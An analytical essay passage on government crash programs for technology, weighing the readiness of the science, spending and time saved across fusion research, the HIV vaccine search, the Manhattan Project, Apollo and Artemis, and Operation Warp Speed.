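D'Souza and colleagues list five conditions that make a problem suitable for a crash program. The first is national importance. Small problems don't justify the cost, and unless the government treats the problem as a top priority, the program's leaders won't get the authority to make agencies cooperate. The second is urgency, meaning that losses grow every week or that the invention loses much of its value after some date. Without urgency, a sponsor can save money by trying approaches one at a time and learning from each failure.

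The problem should also require unusual coordination between government and industry, because a single command can then clear bottlenecks that no agency or company could clear alone. It should have a well-defined technological goal, so the sponsor can specify what the product must do and pay for success. Finally, the commercial market must be inadequate, or companies would solve the problem without help. Buyers of a vaccine, for example, won't pay extra for the protection it gives to strangers. A company may also get about the same price for a product in five years as it would today, so it has little reason to pay for speed.

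Most of these conditions help a sponsor decide whether saving time is worth the money. The condition that the goal be well defined concerns the state of knowledge. D'Souza and colleagues use the technology readiness scale from the Defense Department and NASA, which runs from 1 for basic research to 9 for technology in actual use. They recommend crash programs for technologies in the middle of the scale. Near the bottom, nobody knows enough to write a detailed specification, and near the top, the technology needs wider adoption more than further research.

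But the list puts a clear goal and a ready science under one heading, which is a weakness because a field can have one without the other. A vaccine that prevents HIV infection is a clear goal, but researchers have failed to make one for four decades. Energy research in the 1970s had the opposite problem, because some of the technology worked but the government wanted several things from it at once.

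### Energy research after the oil crises

The Congressional Research Service compared that energy research with the Manhattan Project and Apollo by spending, perceived threat, clarity of goal and the customer for the technology. Energy research matched Apollo's average yearly budget at its peak, but it took a much smaller share of the country's resources:

| Program | Average per year, in 2008 dollars | Share of federal spending in peak year | Share of GDP in peak year | Threat | Customer |
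|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $4 billion | 1.0 percent | 0.4 percent | A German atomic bomb | Government |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $7 billion | 2.2 percent | 0.4 percent | Soviet dominance in space | Government |
| Energy research, 1975–1980 | $7 billion | 0.5 percent | 0.1 percent | Expensive and insecure oil | Private buyers |

President Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war", but the threat was mostly economic and it faded. Who the customer was probably mattered more. The government bought its own bombs and Moon rockets and could ignore their market value, whereas a new source of energy has to compete with oil. Oil prices had fallen steeply by 1986, the year the government closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which it had set up to support large fuel projects that industry considered too risky. Environmental objections, poor administration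 and the Reagan administration's lack of support also contributed to the closure.

The four criteria do not include readiness, yet the comparison explains the disappointing record of energy research fairly well. But energy research differed from the other two programs in so many ways that nobody can tell from this comparison which difference mattered most.

### A fusion reactor with a date and a price

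Nuclear fusion research, one part of the energy program, had a single goal and a timetable. Researchers wanted a demonstration reactor that would generate electricity from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the Sun. According to the yearly figures in Rowberg's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000), federal spending on magnetic fusion rose almost sevenfold between 1971 and 1977, after adjusting for inflation.

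The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) then ran the program. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) offered the government five paces, which it called Logics. Logic I paid for research at an arbitrary level, and the planners warned that it might never lead to a practical power system. The other four had dates and prices, in 1978 dollars:

| Pace | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 | Average per year |
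|---|---|---|---|
| Logic II | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $0.58 billion |
| Logic III | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $0.74 billion |
| Logic IV | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $0.92 billion |
| Logic V | 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.55 billion |

Logic IV spends 59 percent more per year than Logic II and cuts the time from 28 years to 16, an elasticity of about 1.2. It also costs less in total, mainly because it covers the laboratories' running costs for fewer years. This is General Schriever's argument about overhead, but it does not hold for Logic V, which takes 68 percent more money each year than Logic IV to finish in 1990 instead of 1993, an elasticity of about 0.4.

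All these dates depended on the physics going reasonably well. ERDA planned to rate the evidence for each type of reactor as good, fair or poor before committing itself to the next machine. It would start in 1979 with the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped device that holds hot gas in a magnetic field. Under the plan, a decision in 1979 to wait four years for more information could delay the Logic III reactor by six years, from 1998 to 2004.

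Congress never paid for any of the fast programs. The administration chose a slower pace in 1976. A 1980 law set 2000 as the target date for a demonstration reactor, but Congress didn't appropriate the money to meet it. By Rowberg's figures, the program received about $4.5 billion from 1978 through 1998, in 1978 dollars, or 29 percent of the cost of Logic III. In *Reflections on Fusion's History*, Conn (1999) argues that outside events caused all the major rises and falls in support, and that scientific achievements alone never brought a lasting increase.

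The funding surge of the 1970s paid for a much larger machine, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) in Princeton. The fusion physicist Meade notes that construction of TFTR and three foreign tokamaks began before researchers had completed the groundwork, and that these machines had at least 35 times the plasma volume of earlier devices. By the mid-1990s, TFTR and its European counterpart had produced over 10 million watts of fusion power, though only for seconds at a time. The best tokamaks produced about 0.6 times the power used to heat their plasma, while a working reactor would need to produce more than ten times its heating power. In its budget request for 1996, the Department of Energy aimed for a demonstration plant by about 2025 and a commercial one by about 2040.

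Stephen Dean, who chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, blames the delay largely on money. The United States never built a major successor to TFTR, and Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, thinks one canceled machine would probably have achieved ignition by the time he wrote. He has an obvious stake, but the program got only 29 percent of its planned budget, so it was hardly a fair test of the timetable.

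Worldwide spending on fusion gives some reason to doubt the timetable. ERDA estimated in 1976 that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort, measured in man-years. If spending followed the same ratio through 1998, the world spent very roughly $13.6 billion, not far below the cost of Logic III, and no country had a demonstration reactor by then. The comparison is too harsh, because several countries building similar machines at the same time make less progress than one country building a series of larger ones. Still, it suggests that the planners underestimated how much they had left to learn.

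Money has since returned to fusion. Gibney (2026), in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*, reports almost $10 billion of private investment over the past decade and promises of commercial plants by the early 2030s. As of August 2026, only one machine had achieved net fusion energy, according to Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, which comes from a company that hopes to build the next. That machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, compresses fuel with lasers. It came out of a military research program and was not part of ERDA's plan for magnetic fusion.

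### The HIV vaccine

The search for an HIV vaccine had the clear goal and the urgency that energy research lacked. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, and said she hoped a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. Tests in people began in 1987. Governments, foundations and companies have since spent billions of dollars, but there is still no vaccine.

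*攻坚40余年，HIV疫苗研发终见曙光* (Zhang, 2026) describes what went wrong in the search for an HIV vaccine. Researchers began by copying the successful hepatitis B vaccine, using an artificial version of the protein on the surface of the virus. But HIV mutates so quickly that antibodies against one strain often fail against others. Researchers then tried to make the immune system's T cells kill infected cells, and added more of the virus's proteins to their vaccines. For a long time they did not know which immune response they needed, and could only look for it by running one large trial after another.

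Merck's T-cell HIV vaccine failed in 2007. The best result came from a 2009 trial in Thailand, where a vaccine reduced infections by about 31 percent, too little to be useful. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) adds that the immune system tends to attack the most conspicuous parts of the virus, which act as decoys because they differ from strain to strain.

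A larger budget could have paid for more of these trials at once, but vaccines based on the same mistaken idea of what protects people would all have failed. Progress came from studying people who already had the virus. In the 1990s scientists found that some of them produce antibodies that work against many strains, and a team at Scripps Research later screened about 1,800 infected people and found two especially powerful antibodies. Researchers now try to guide the immune system toward such antibodies with a series of different injections. In 2026 several teams succeeded in doing this in monkeys. In small human trials, almost everyone who received one such vaccine produced early forms of the antibodies, but no vaccine has yet produced mature ones in people. Some schedules involve more than ten ingredients, and the injections have to be given in order.

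The screening is some evidence against the view that nobody can schedule discoveries. Laboratories can easily divide up the work of testing 1,800 people for an antibody, and a sponsor could have paid for it sooner. The Human Genome Project is further evidence, because it produced new knowledge on a deadline by methods that researchers could largely plan. A surge can probably speed up discovery when researchers know how to look for what they are missing, but HIV researchers spent years without knowing what to look for.

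HIV drugs have done far better than HIV vaccines. Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026) reports that 32.1 million of the 40 million people with HIV are on treatment, and that an injection given twice a year can prevent infection. Drugs and vaccines were sought in the same emergency, so a lack of urgency can't explain why the drugs came and the vaccine did not. Profits may explain some of the difference, since patients take HIV drugs for life. But drug developers also had an easier scientific problem, because they only had to block a step in the virus's reproduction.

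This is the best evidence so far for the view, though it concerns decades of sustained work rather than a crash program. It shows that money and urgency were not enough to produce a vaccine, but not how many years a surge might have saved.

### Judging readiness beforehand

In hindsight, the science of HIV vaccines clearly wasn't ready in 1984. But if failure is the only evidence that a science was unready, no failure can count against the view. A fair test requires people to judge readiness before they know how the program will end.

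D'Souza and colleagues place the technology behind the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 at about 6 or 7 on the readiness scale just before the pandemic. They cite a government report from 2021, when the vaccines had already worked. Doubts were common earlier. In a model of the vaccines in development when the American program chose its candidates, the most promising mRNA vaccines each had about a 22 percent chance of success, compared with 29 percent for the leading vaccines based on older methods. Some experts put the mRNA vaccines' chances close to zero.

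Officials were too optimistic about HIV, as Heckler's hope shows, and about fusion. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission was aiming to demonstrate the feasibility of fusion within about 11 years, but tokamaks only came close to breaking even in the 1990s. People who judged readiness in advance therefore made mistakes in both directions. The state of knowledge could still determine how fast a program goes, but knowing that is little help to a sponsor who can't measure it.

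Narrower questions may work better than an overall rating. Before the wartime flu program began, anyone could have checked whether scientists knew how to grow the virus. Another useful question for a new vaccine is whether people recover from the disease and become immune. Most people recover from flu, but almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, and doctors had good reason to suspect this long before the large vaccine trials failed.

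D'Souza and colleagues have also made a judgment in advance, about Alzheimer's disease. They say it arguably doesn't qualify for a full crash program, partly because it may need more basic research, but also because it lacks the urgency of a pandemic and a cure would earn enormous profits without government help. A failed crash program would support their view of readiness, but their prediction will remain untested unless someone starts one.

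### The programs people remember

Testing the view also requires a fair sample of crash programs, including failures. D'Souza and colleagues built their sample by asking the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet for important projects led by the US government that had a deadline and aimed to produce or invent something tangible. They then removed the smaller projects and obvious misfits, such as the New Deal.

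The bigger problem is that a chatbot learns from what people have written, and people write far more about the Moon landing than about canceled projects. Of the seven "innovation missions" on the final list, only the Strategic Defense Initiative, a $63 billion attempt to build missile defenses in space, clearly missed its goal. The list omits fusion, synthetic fuels and the anthrax work that the same paper cites as a failure.

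Forgetting can greatly distort the record. Suppose the government ran 20 crash programs and 8 succeeded, a success rate of 40 percent. If a list includes nine-tenths of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, about 86 percent of the programs on it will be successes.

Politicians and campaigners choose their examples in a similar way. Wellerstein found that calls for "a new Manhattan Project" were rare during the Cold War and became common after the Soviet Union fell. By 2013 he was seeing one almost every week, for causes as varied as solar power and nutritional supplements. He suggests that people invoke the War on Cancer less often because cancer still kills so many people that the effort looks like a failure.

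The most important missing cases for testing the view that knowledge decides are programs that had the science and failed anyway. Without them, we can see that successful programs usually started with much of the science in place, but not how often having the science is enough. Synthetic fuel is probably one such case, since Germany had made fuel from coal on a large scale during the Second World War. Budget records would be a better place than memory to start looking for others, because an agency must request money before anyone knows how the program will turn out.

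## How much time the Manhattan Project and Apollo saved

The Manhattan Project and Apollo help us estimate how much time a successful crash program saves, because other countries pursued the same goals and because NASA told President Kennedy in 1962 what an earlier Moon landing would cost. Both projects succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often crash programs fail.

### From fission to the first bomb

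Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in December 1938, and the US Army tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945. The crash program occupied only about the second half of those six and a half years. President Roosevelt set up a small Uranium Committee in 1939, and its first research grant was $6,000. He tentatively approved building a bomb in January 1942 and gave final approval that December.

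An early plan for the Manhattan Project, cited by the Congressional Research Service, allowed about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, guessed $400 million, according to Wellerstein's article for the Federation of American Scientists. The project ended up costing about $2 billion, well over ten times the amount in the early plan, but the bomb was ready only about half a year after the end of 1944. The workforce peaked at around 125,000 in June 1944, nearly one in every thousand Americans.

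Secrecy helped the Manhattan Project's managers spend money to save time. Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for. A public program whose cost had risen fivefold would probably have lost months to hearings.

### Several routes to the same material

Most of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, because producing the fuel was the hardest part of making a bomb. A bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which is made in a reactor. Uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the rest of the uranium, so engineers have to use its slightly lower weight to separate it. In 1942 nobody knew which method of producing either fuel would work on an industrial scale,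 so the project's leaders backed five at once. They soon gave up on gas centrifuges, kept heavy-water reactors only as a reserve, and later added thermal diffusion, which separates uranium by heating it on one side and cooling it on the other.

Four methods produced material for the bombs. The costs come from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history:

| Method | Cost | Main uncertainty when construction began | Use |
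|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation (Oak Ridge) | $478 million | Whether laboratory equipment would work at full size | Finished the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Gaseous diffusion (Oak Ridge) | $512 million | What to make the filter from | Partly enriched the uranium |
| Thermal diffusion (Oak Ridge) | $16 million | Few, since the Navy had already tried it on a small scale | Slightly enriched the uranium |
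| Plutonium reactors (Hanford) | $390 million | Whether a large reactor would run steadily | Supplied the July 1945 test and the Nagasaki bomb |

The managers also used concurrency on a huge scale. Work on the gaseous diffusion plant began in 1943, although its designers did not settle on a workable filter until 1944. At Hanford, construction of the first full-size reactor began before the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge had started up. When the Hanford reactor first ran at high power, in September 1944, the chain reaction died out because a by-product, xenon-135, was absorbing neutrons. Engineers from the chemical company DuPont had left room for about a third more fuel than the physicists had asked for, and adding that fuel solved the problem. Without the extra room, building before testing might have lost more time than it saved.

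Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost little by comparison but nearly delayed the plutonium bomb. Its scientists had planned to use a gun design, which fires one piece of plutonium into another. In July 1944 they concluded that plutonium from a reactor gives off too many stray neutrons for this to work. They switched to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, and needed another year to perfect it. The gun design did work with uranium, and by the spring of 1945 its designers were waiting for Oak Ridge to produce enough uranium.

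Enough uranium arrived in late July, within about two weeks of the plutonium test. In hindsight, the project could have abandoned either material and still had its first bomb by early August. Abandoning one might have freed engineers to speed up the other. But the leaders could not have known in 1942 which one to abandon, and the failure of the plutonium gun shows how easily they could have chosen badly. Backing both mainly protected the project against a long delay and gave it a second bomb within days of the first.

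The uranium methods saved time in a different way. No single method would have produced enough material by that summer, but together they did once managers connected them.

### When the bomb would have come otherwise

Ordinary research budgets could never have produced a bomb, since most of the work was building giant factories. The realistic alternative to the Manhattan Project is therefore a later or slower crash program, perhaps by another country. The British, German and Soviet programs give some idea of how long that might have taken.

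Germany had a head start and a small program. Wellerstein notes that it explored the idea of atomic bombs but never committed the people or money needed to make them. When the war in Europe ended, German physicists still had not built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had done in December 1942. This suggests that a modest American effort would have taken much longer than the Manhattan Project. But Germany had driven out many of its best physicists, and those who remained were working under bombardment, so a small American program would probably have done better than the German one.

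In July 1941, before the United States had reached the same view, a British government committee of scientists concluded that an atomic bomb could be built, and expected enough uranium for the first one by the end of 1943. Britain then merged its effort into the American one. It restarted its own program in January 1947 and tested a bomb in October 1952, five years and nine months later. Britain spent far less than the United States, but it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, so a country starting from nothing with similar spending would have needed longer.

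The Soviet Union turned its small wartime program into a crash program in August 1945 and tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949. That bomb was essentially a copy of the American plutonium bomb, for which Soviet spies had supplied detailed plans. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved one to two years. But the Soviet Union was short of uranium and had just lost much of its industry, which made its program slower than an American one would have been.

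The Soviet and British programs also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Without that knowledge, a government would have been slower to risk billions on one, especially in peacetime. If the United States had waited until after the war, the first bomb would probably have come in the early or middle 1950s. The Manhattan Project thus plausibly saved five to ten years. A saving of under four years seems unlikely, because someone would have had to beat the Soviet date without the stolen plans or the example of Hiroshima.

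The United States could also have started sooner. Wellerstein calls the years before the British calculations arrived "not-terribly-productive". Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the Uranium Committee, kept the British reports in his safe, and his colleagues had not seen them when the physicist Mark Oliphant visited from Britain in August 1941. A more energetic committee might have produced the bomb perhaps a year earlier. It could hardly have saved all three years, because researchers did not identify plutonium until early 1941 and nobody could have designed a factory to make it before then.

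### Apollo and the race that paid for it

Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961, when the country had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed in July 1969, eight years and two months later. Dreier (2026) estimates in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by then. The Congressional Research Service's estimate is much lower, at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, probably because Dreier includes more of the supporting work and adjusts for aerospace costs rising faster than general prices.

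NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, and its contractors' workforce grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Together, the two workforces grew almost ninefold. They could grow without the years of recruiting and training this would normally take because the aerospace industry had engineers to spare. The aircraft maker McDonnell, for example, was finishing its design work on the Phantom fighter and wanted to move people to Gemini, the two-person spacecraft NASA used to prepare for Apollo.

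The date when people would have reached the Moon without the surge is even harder to estimate than the date when they would have built the bomb. NASA's 1959 long-range plan put a landing sometime after 1970. In 1964 the Soviet Union committed itself to a landing, but its Moon rocket failed on all four test flights and it abandoned the program. No country except the United States has landed people on the Moon. Kennedy told his advisers "I'm not that interested in space" and justified the expense by the need to beat the Soviets. Without that rivalry, the landing could easily have come decades later.

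Apollo may have saved more years than the Manhattan Project, but much of the saving came from deciding to go to the Moon at all, a reason that doesn't apply to every technology. Someone would have wanted an atomic bomb sooner or later, whereas nobody since Apollo has wanted another Moon landing enough to pay for one at the same pace.

### What six months cost in 1962

In the fall of 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programs, told Kennedy that extra money could speed up Apollo. Kennedy asked NASA's head, James Webb, how much it would cost. Webb replied in a letter (NASA 1962) that the current plan aimed for a landing in late 1967. Landing six months sooner would need another $427 million in fiscal year 1963. Landing in late 1966 would need about $900 million more in fiscal 1963 and $800 million more in fiscal 1964, with later costs 10 to 15 percent higher.

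The $427 million would have paid for more work on the rockets, for spacecraft parts that NASA had put off buying, and for an earlier Gemini mission to practice meeting another craft in orbit. The late-1966 date left no room for a serious failure and required a true crash program, with double and triple shifts, tests of all the rocket stages at once, and backup designs for some components.

David Bell, the budget director, gave Kennedy a year-by-year forecast for each date in a November 1962 *Memorandum for the President*. Adding up his figures for 1963 through 1967, and counting the time from the end of 1962, gives:

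| Target date | Total cost | Time left | Average per year | Elasticity compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1967 | $15.1 billion | 5 years | $3.0 billion | |
| Mid-1967 | $15.1 billion | 4.5 years | $3.4 billion | 1.0 |
| Late 1966 | $16.9 billion | 4 years | $4.2 billion | 0.5 |

On Bell's figures, saving the first six months added nothing to the total cost, because spending $400 million more in 1963 allowed NASA to spend $400 million less across 1965 and 1966. Saving the next six months cost $1.8 billion, or $300 million per month. Moving the landing forward by the full year implies an elasticity of about 0.66. Webb's higher estimate of the later costs would reduce this to about 0.6.

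Holmes was slightly less optimistic about the cheaper option. He told Kennedy on November 21 that spending in later years would be the same on either schedule. On that assumption, the first six months cost $427 million and their elasticity falls to about 0.8. Kennedy recorded the discussion, which appears in Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*.

Holmes said the money would speed up the landing. But when Kennedy asked whether $440 million would save six months, Webb said he doubted it would save much time, though it would provide some insurance against delay. If he was right, the elasticity was close to zero. Robert Seamans, NASA's third-ranking official, said NASA could schedule the landing six months earlier, but that a crash program that runs into trouble can take longer to sort out than a better-paced one.

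Both men had reasons to slant their answers. Holmes wanted the money for his own program and privately worried that even the existing schedule would slip without it. Webb did not want to fight Congress for supplemental funding or let Apollo crowd out the rest of NASA's work. He also feared that contractors would use any talk of a crash program to add people he did not need. Boeing had offered to put 7,000 workers on the first stage of the Saturn rocket, where NASA planned to use 3,900, and Webb thought the smaller group would do a better job.

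The dates were also uncertain. Webb wrote in his letter that any target so far ahead had no better than an even chance of being met, and Bell expected delays of as much as a year. Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, pointed out that NASA had planned to fly the earlier Mercury spacecraft within 18 to 24 months and had taken 39. The elasticities above therefore estimate how much NASA could shorten its schedule if nothing went wrong.

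### What set the date of the landing

Kennedy did not provide the extra money, and the schedule slipped badly. Holmes resigned in June 1963. His successor, George Mueller, calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. According to NASA's *Background and Analysis*, by the historian Dwayne Day, Mueller recovered the time by cutting test flights. NASA had planned to test the rocket's parts separately over several flights, but Mueller decided to test them all together. He reduced the planned uncrewed Saturn V launches from six to three, and NASA needed only two.

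If Mueller's forecast was right, this change saved up to two years without a budget increase. It was also risky, because a failure on an early flight would have been harder to diagnose. Holmes had expected the same delay and had asked for more money to prevent it.

Day argues that more money would not have changed the date, because NASA had no Lunar Module capable of landing until the summer of 1969. He says technical problems, not a shortage of people, held up its designers. The budget supports part of this argument. The Lunar Module accounted for $2.2 billion of Apollo's $19.4 billion, and the Saturn V rockets for $6.4 billion. Most of the items on Webb's list would have sped up parts of the program that were not the last to be ready.

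But Day doesn't rule out that extra money could have helped the Lunar Module itself. NASA hired the aircraft company Grumman to build it in November 1962, a year after hiring a company to build the main spacecraft, because it first had to decide on a route to the Moon that needed a separate lander. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history of the spacecraft, notes that funding for the module was uncertain that winter. A faster decision, or a second company working on a rival lander, might have saved some months.

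Day also attributes a delay of more than a year to the fire that killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967. If the Lunar Module could not have been ready before 1969 anyway, the fire probably delayed the landing by much less. NASA had promised a landing by the end of the decade, instead of 1967, because Webb had asked for two years of margin, and NASA used nearly all of that margin.

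### Artemis as the slower comparison

Artemis, NASA's current program to return people to the Moon, is close to a repeat of Apollo with less money. Dreier projects that it will have spent about $105 billion by a first landing in 2028, compared with Apollo's $290 billion. If it lands at the end of that year, it will have taken 11 years from December 2017, when President Trump made the Moon NASA's main goal, at about $9.5 billion a year. Apollo took 8.2 years at about $35 billion a year. Spending 3.7 times as fast thus shortened the work by only a quarter, an elasticity of about 0.2.

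The landing date is still uncertain. NASA has turned Artemis III, originally the landing mission, into a test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV (Chandra, *Artemis Rewritten*, 2026). In October 2026 officials said that Artemis III was on track for the middle of 2027 (Aerospace America, *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III*, 2026). CBS News reports that NASA will choose between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin only after further tests (*NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026). *NASA'S Human Landing System* (Creech) lists an in-space propellant transfer and an uncrewed demonstration among SpaceX's remaining milestones. If the landing slipped to 2030 and spending continued at the same rate, the elasticity would rise to about 0.35.

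Even then, the figure would mostly reflect differences between the programs. Artemis began with half a century of knowledge about the Moon, whereas Kennedy's science adviser complained in 1962 that "We don't know a damn thing about the surface of the Moon." NASA also started work on Orion, the Artemis crew capsule, in 2006, so counting from 2017 understates the program's length and cost. SpaceX and Blue Origin are developing their landers under fixed-price contracts and paying part of the cost themselves, and Dreier's total leaves out their share.

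Artemis also has a harder goal than Apollo, since NASA wants much larger landers and eventually a base. Some of its money went to things that won't help the landing. *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* (Dinner, 2026) describes one large example. NASA also lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025, leaving it with roughly 14,000 people.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blames Artemis's slow pace more on bureaucracy, lobbying by suppliers and long gaps between flights than on a lack of money. In a speech published by Cowing (2026) as *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, he held up Apollo's pace as the model, with only nine months between its first crewed flight and the Moon landing. Isaacman has an interest in blaming his predecessors. But if he is even partly right, Artemis would not have moved as fast as Apollo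 even with Apollo's budget.

Dreier emphasizes when the money arrived. Apollo's budget grew tenfold in its first few years, when engineers had the most problems to solve, while Artemis received about the same amount each year for most of its existence. Two programs with the same average budget could therefore finish years apart, and an elasticity based on average spending would not account for the difference.

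### How the three views fare

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that spending on parallel approaches can save time, though much of that spending protected against failure. Apollo provides less evidence because NASA mostly chose one design for each vehicle and one company to build it, leaving few alternatives if work fell behind. Bell's forecasts fit Scherer's claim that each further cut in development time costs more than the last, but they are planners' estimates, not results from two completed programs.

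Apollo fits Brooks's view better, because Mueller saved time by removing steps and the date depended on one vehicle that took a small share of the money. But the original surge, a ninefold increase in people, turned a vague plan for the 1970s into a landing in 1969. Only the last few hundred million dollars may have saved no time. The elasticity was probably high for the first large increases and low by late 1962, at least for spending spread across the whole program.

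Both programs also had much of the basic science they needed by the time they received their largest sums, as D'Souza and colleagues would expect. Roosevelt gave final approval for the bomb in the same month that Fermi's reactor first sustained a chain reaction. But both programs still had more to learn. The Manhattan Project learned about xenon in reactors and the flaw in its plutonium gun only after it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. NASA sent 21 robotic missions to the Moon in seven years, partly to find out whether a spacecraft could safely land there. Unlike HIV vaccine researchers, researchers in both programs knew what they had to find out and how to look for it.

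The early history of the bomb also complicates the advice to wait until a technology is ready. In 1939 a budget of billions would have been useless, but a few hundred thousand dollars for physics experiments might have made the later program possible months sooner, at far less cost than saving the same time later.

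## Where Operation Warp Speed saved time

COVID-19 vaccine developers started with far more of the science they needed than the Uranium Committee had in 1939. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Eleven months later, on December 11, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took four years to develop, according to Agarwal and Gaule's *What Drives Innovation?* (2022).

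Operation Warp Speed, run by the US health and defense departments, aimed to produce 300 million vaccine doses, with the first ready by January 2021. President Trump announced it on May 15, 2020. By then the Pfizer vaccine and a similar one from Moderna, a much smaller American company, were already in human trials, so the program can't have sped up their design.

### The usual ten years, stage by stage

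Vaccine developers normally finish one stage before they pay for the next. The usual times for the first three stages below come from the CGO, a policy research center, and the other figures are rougher:

| Stage | Usual time | Time in 2020 | Time saved | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 to 4 years | Under 10 weeks | 2 to 4 years | Earlier science |
| Animal tests | 1 to 2 years | Partly in the same weeks, partly during human trials | 1 to 2 years | Earlier science, regulation |
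| Three phases of human trials | 3 to 9 years | About 8 months | 2 to 8 years | Money, regulation, infection rates |
| Review | About a year | 3 weeks | About 11 months | Regulation |
| Expanding manufacture | Months or years after approval | Began during the trials | Perhaps 3 months or more | Money |

The CGO gives 3 to 9 years for the first phase of human trials, but that range makes sense only for all three phases together.

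Most of the time saved on design came from earlier research, which no budget in 2020 could have bought. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, researchers studied the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, and later learned how to stabilize it, so they knew what a vaccine should train the immune system to recognize. Scientists had also been working since the late 1980s on mRNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins. An mRNA vaccine delivers the instructions for the spike, so its designers needed only the virus's published genetic sequence and didn't have to grow the virus. Agarwal and Gaule also cite research which found that scientists learned much of what they used against COVID-19 from the long, unsuccessful search for an HIV vaccine.

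Earlier research also shortened animal testing. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit for Congress, describes a company that saw no need for new animal safety studies because it had already run more than ten on other vaccines made with the same technology. The FDA also allowed companies to begin human trials before finishing certain animal studies, and at least half of the six companies in the program did so.

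### Why the trials took eight months

Phase 1 usually tests a vaccine's safety on fewer than 100 people, phase 2 tests for side effects and signs of effectiveness in up to several hundred, and phase 3 tests in thousands whether the vaccine protects them. Companies normally run the phases in sequence because each costs more than the one before, and they avoid paying for the later phases if the vaccine fails early. In 2020, every company that reached phase 3 started it before finishing phase 1.

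One company told GAO that it moved from phase 2 to phase 3 in three weeks instead of the usual six months. Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) attributes the six months to a backlog at the FDA. But the company said it would normally spend that time reviewing its own data before meeting the FDA, so part of the saving came from the company working faster. Another company saved time by not looking for the lowest dose that worked, accepting that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary. If material later ran short, that could mean fewer doses.

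High infection rates shortened the phase 3 trials, which end when enough participants have fallen ill. Pfizer planned its final analysis for 164 cases. Suppose 20,000 volunteers receive a placebo, 20,000 receive a vaccine that prevents 95 percent of cases, and one unprotected person in a thousand falls ill each week. The trial then records about 21 cases a week and reaches 164 in eight weeks. At a tenth of that infection rate, it would take a year and a half. A sponsor could make up the difference by recruiting ten times as many volunteers, so money can shorten this stage, though at great expense.

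Some of the waiting time was fixed. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half the participants. The trial began on July 27, so even the first participants could not complete both periods before the middle of October. Pfizer announced its first results on November 9 and applied for authorization on November 20, soon after it had the safety data. It had not expected to reach 164 cases until December, but it could have applied with fewer, so the surge in infections that autumn probably saved a few weeks at most. Much more time was saved because the disease was already widespread when the trial began.

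The FDA sped up the vaccines in some ways and slowed them in another. It took two weeks to issue a kind of guidance that normally takes a year, and it used emergency authorization, which required about two months of safety data instead of the six or more usually needed for a full license. But after consulting the agency, Pfizer dropped its plan to look at the results after 32 cases and waited for at least 62.

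### What the money bought

Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines based on three technologies. D'Souza and colleagues use a model of 20 leading candidates to show why the mix mattered. If their outcomes were independent, the four candidates with the best odds, about 29 percent each, would have had a 74 percent chance of at least one success. But three of them used killed virus, and all three would fail if that method didn't work against COVID-19. This shared risk lowers the chance to 63 percent. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to 66 percent, even though the mRNA vaccine had worse odds on its own.

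Both of the program's mRNA vaccines worked, so in hindsight the other four mostly provided insurance, though they could easily have mattered more. Vaccines that use a harmless virus to carry the instructions for the spike protein looked more promising than mRNA vaccines at the time. If the United States had relied on them, Americans would have waited until the end of February 2021 for Janssen's.

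The program also paid companies to build up production before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked. A company rarely takes that risk on its own, because having doses ready early earns it little extra. The program used both grants, which covered costs whether or not a vaccine succeeded, and guaranteed purchases, which paid only for doses.

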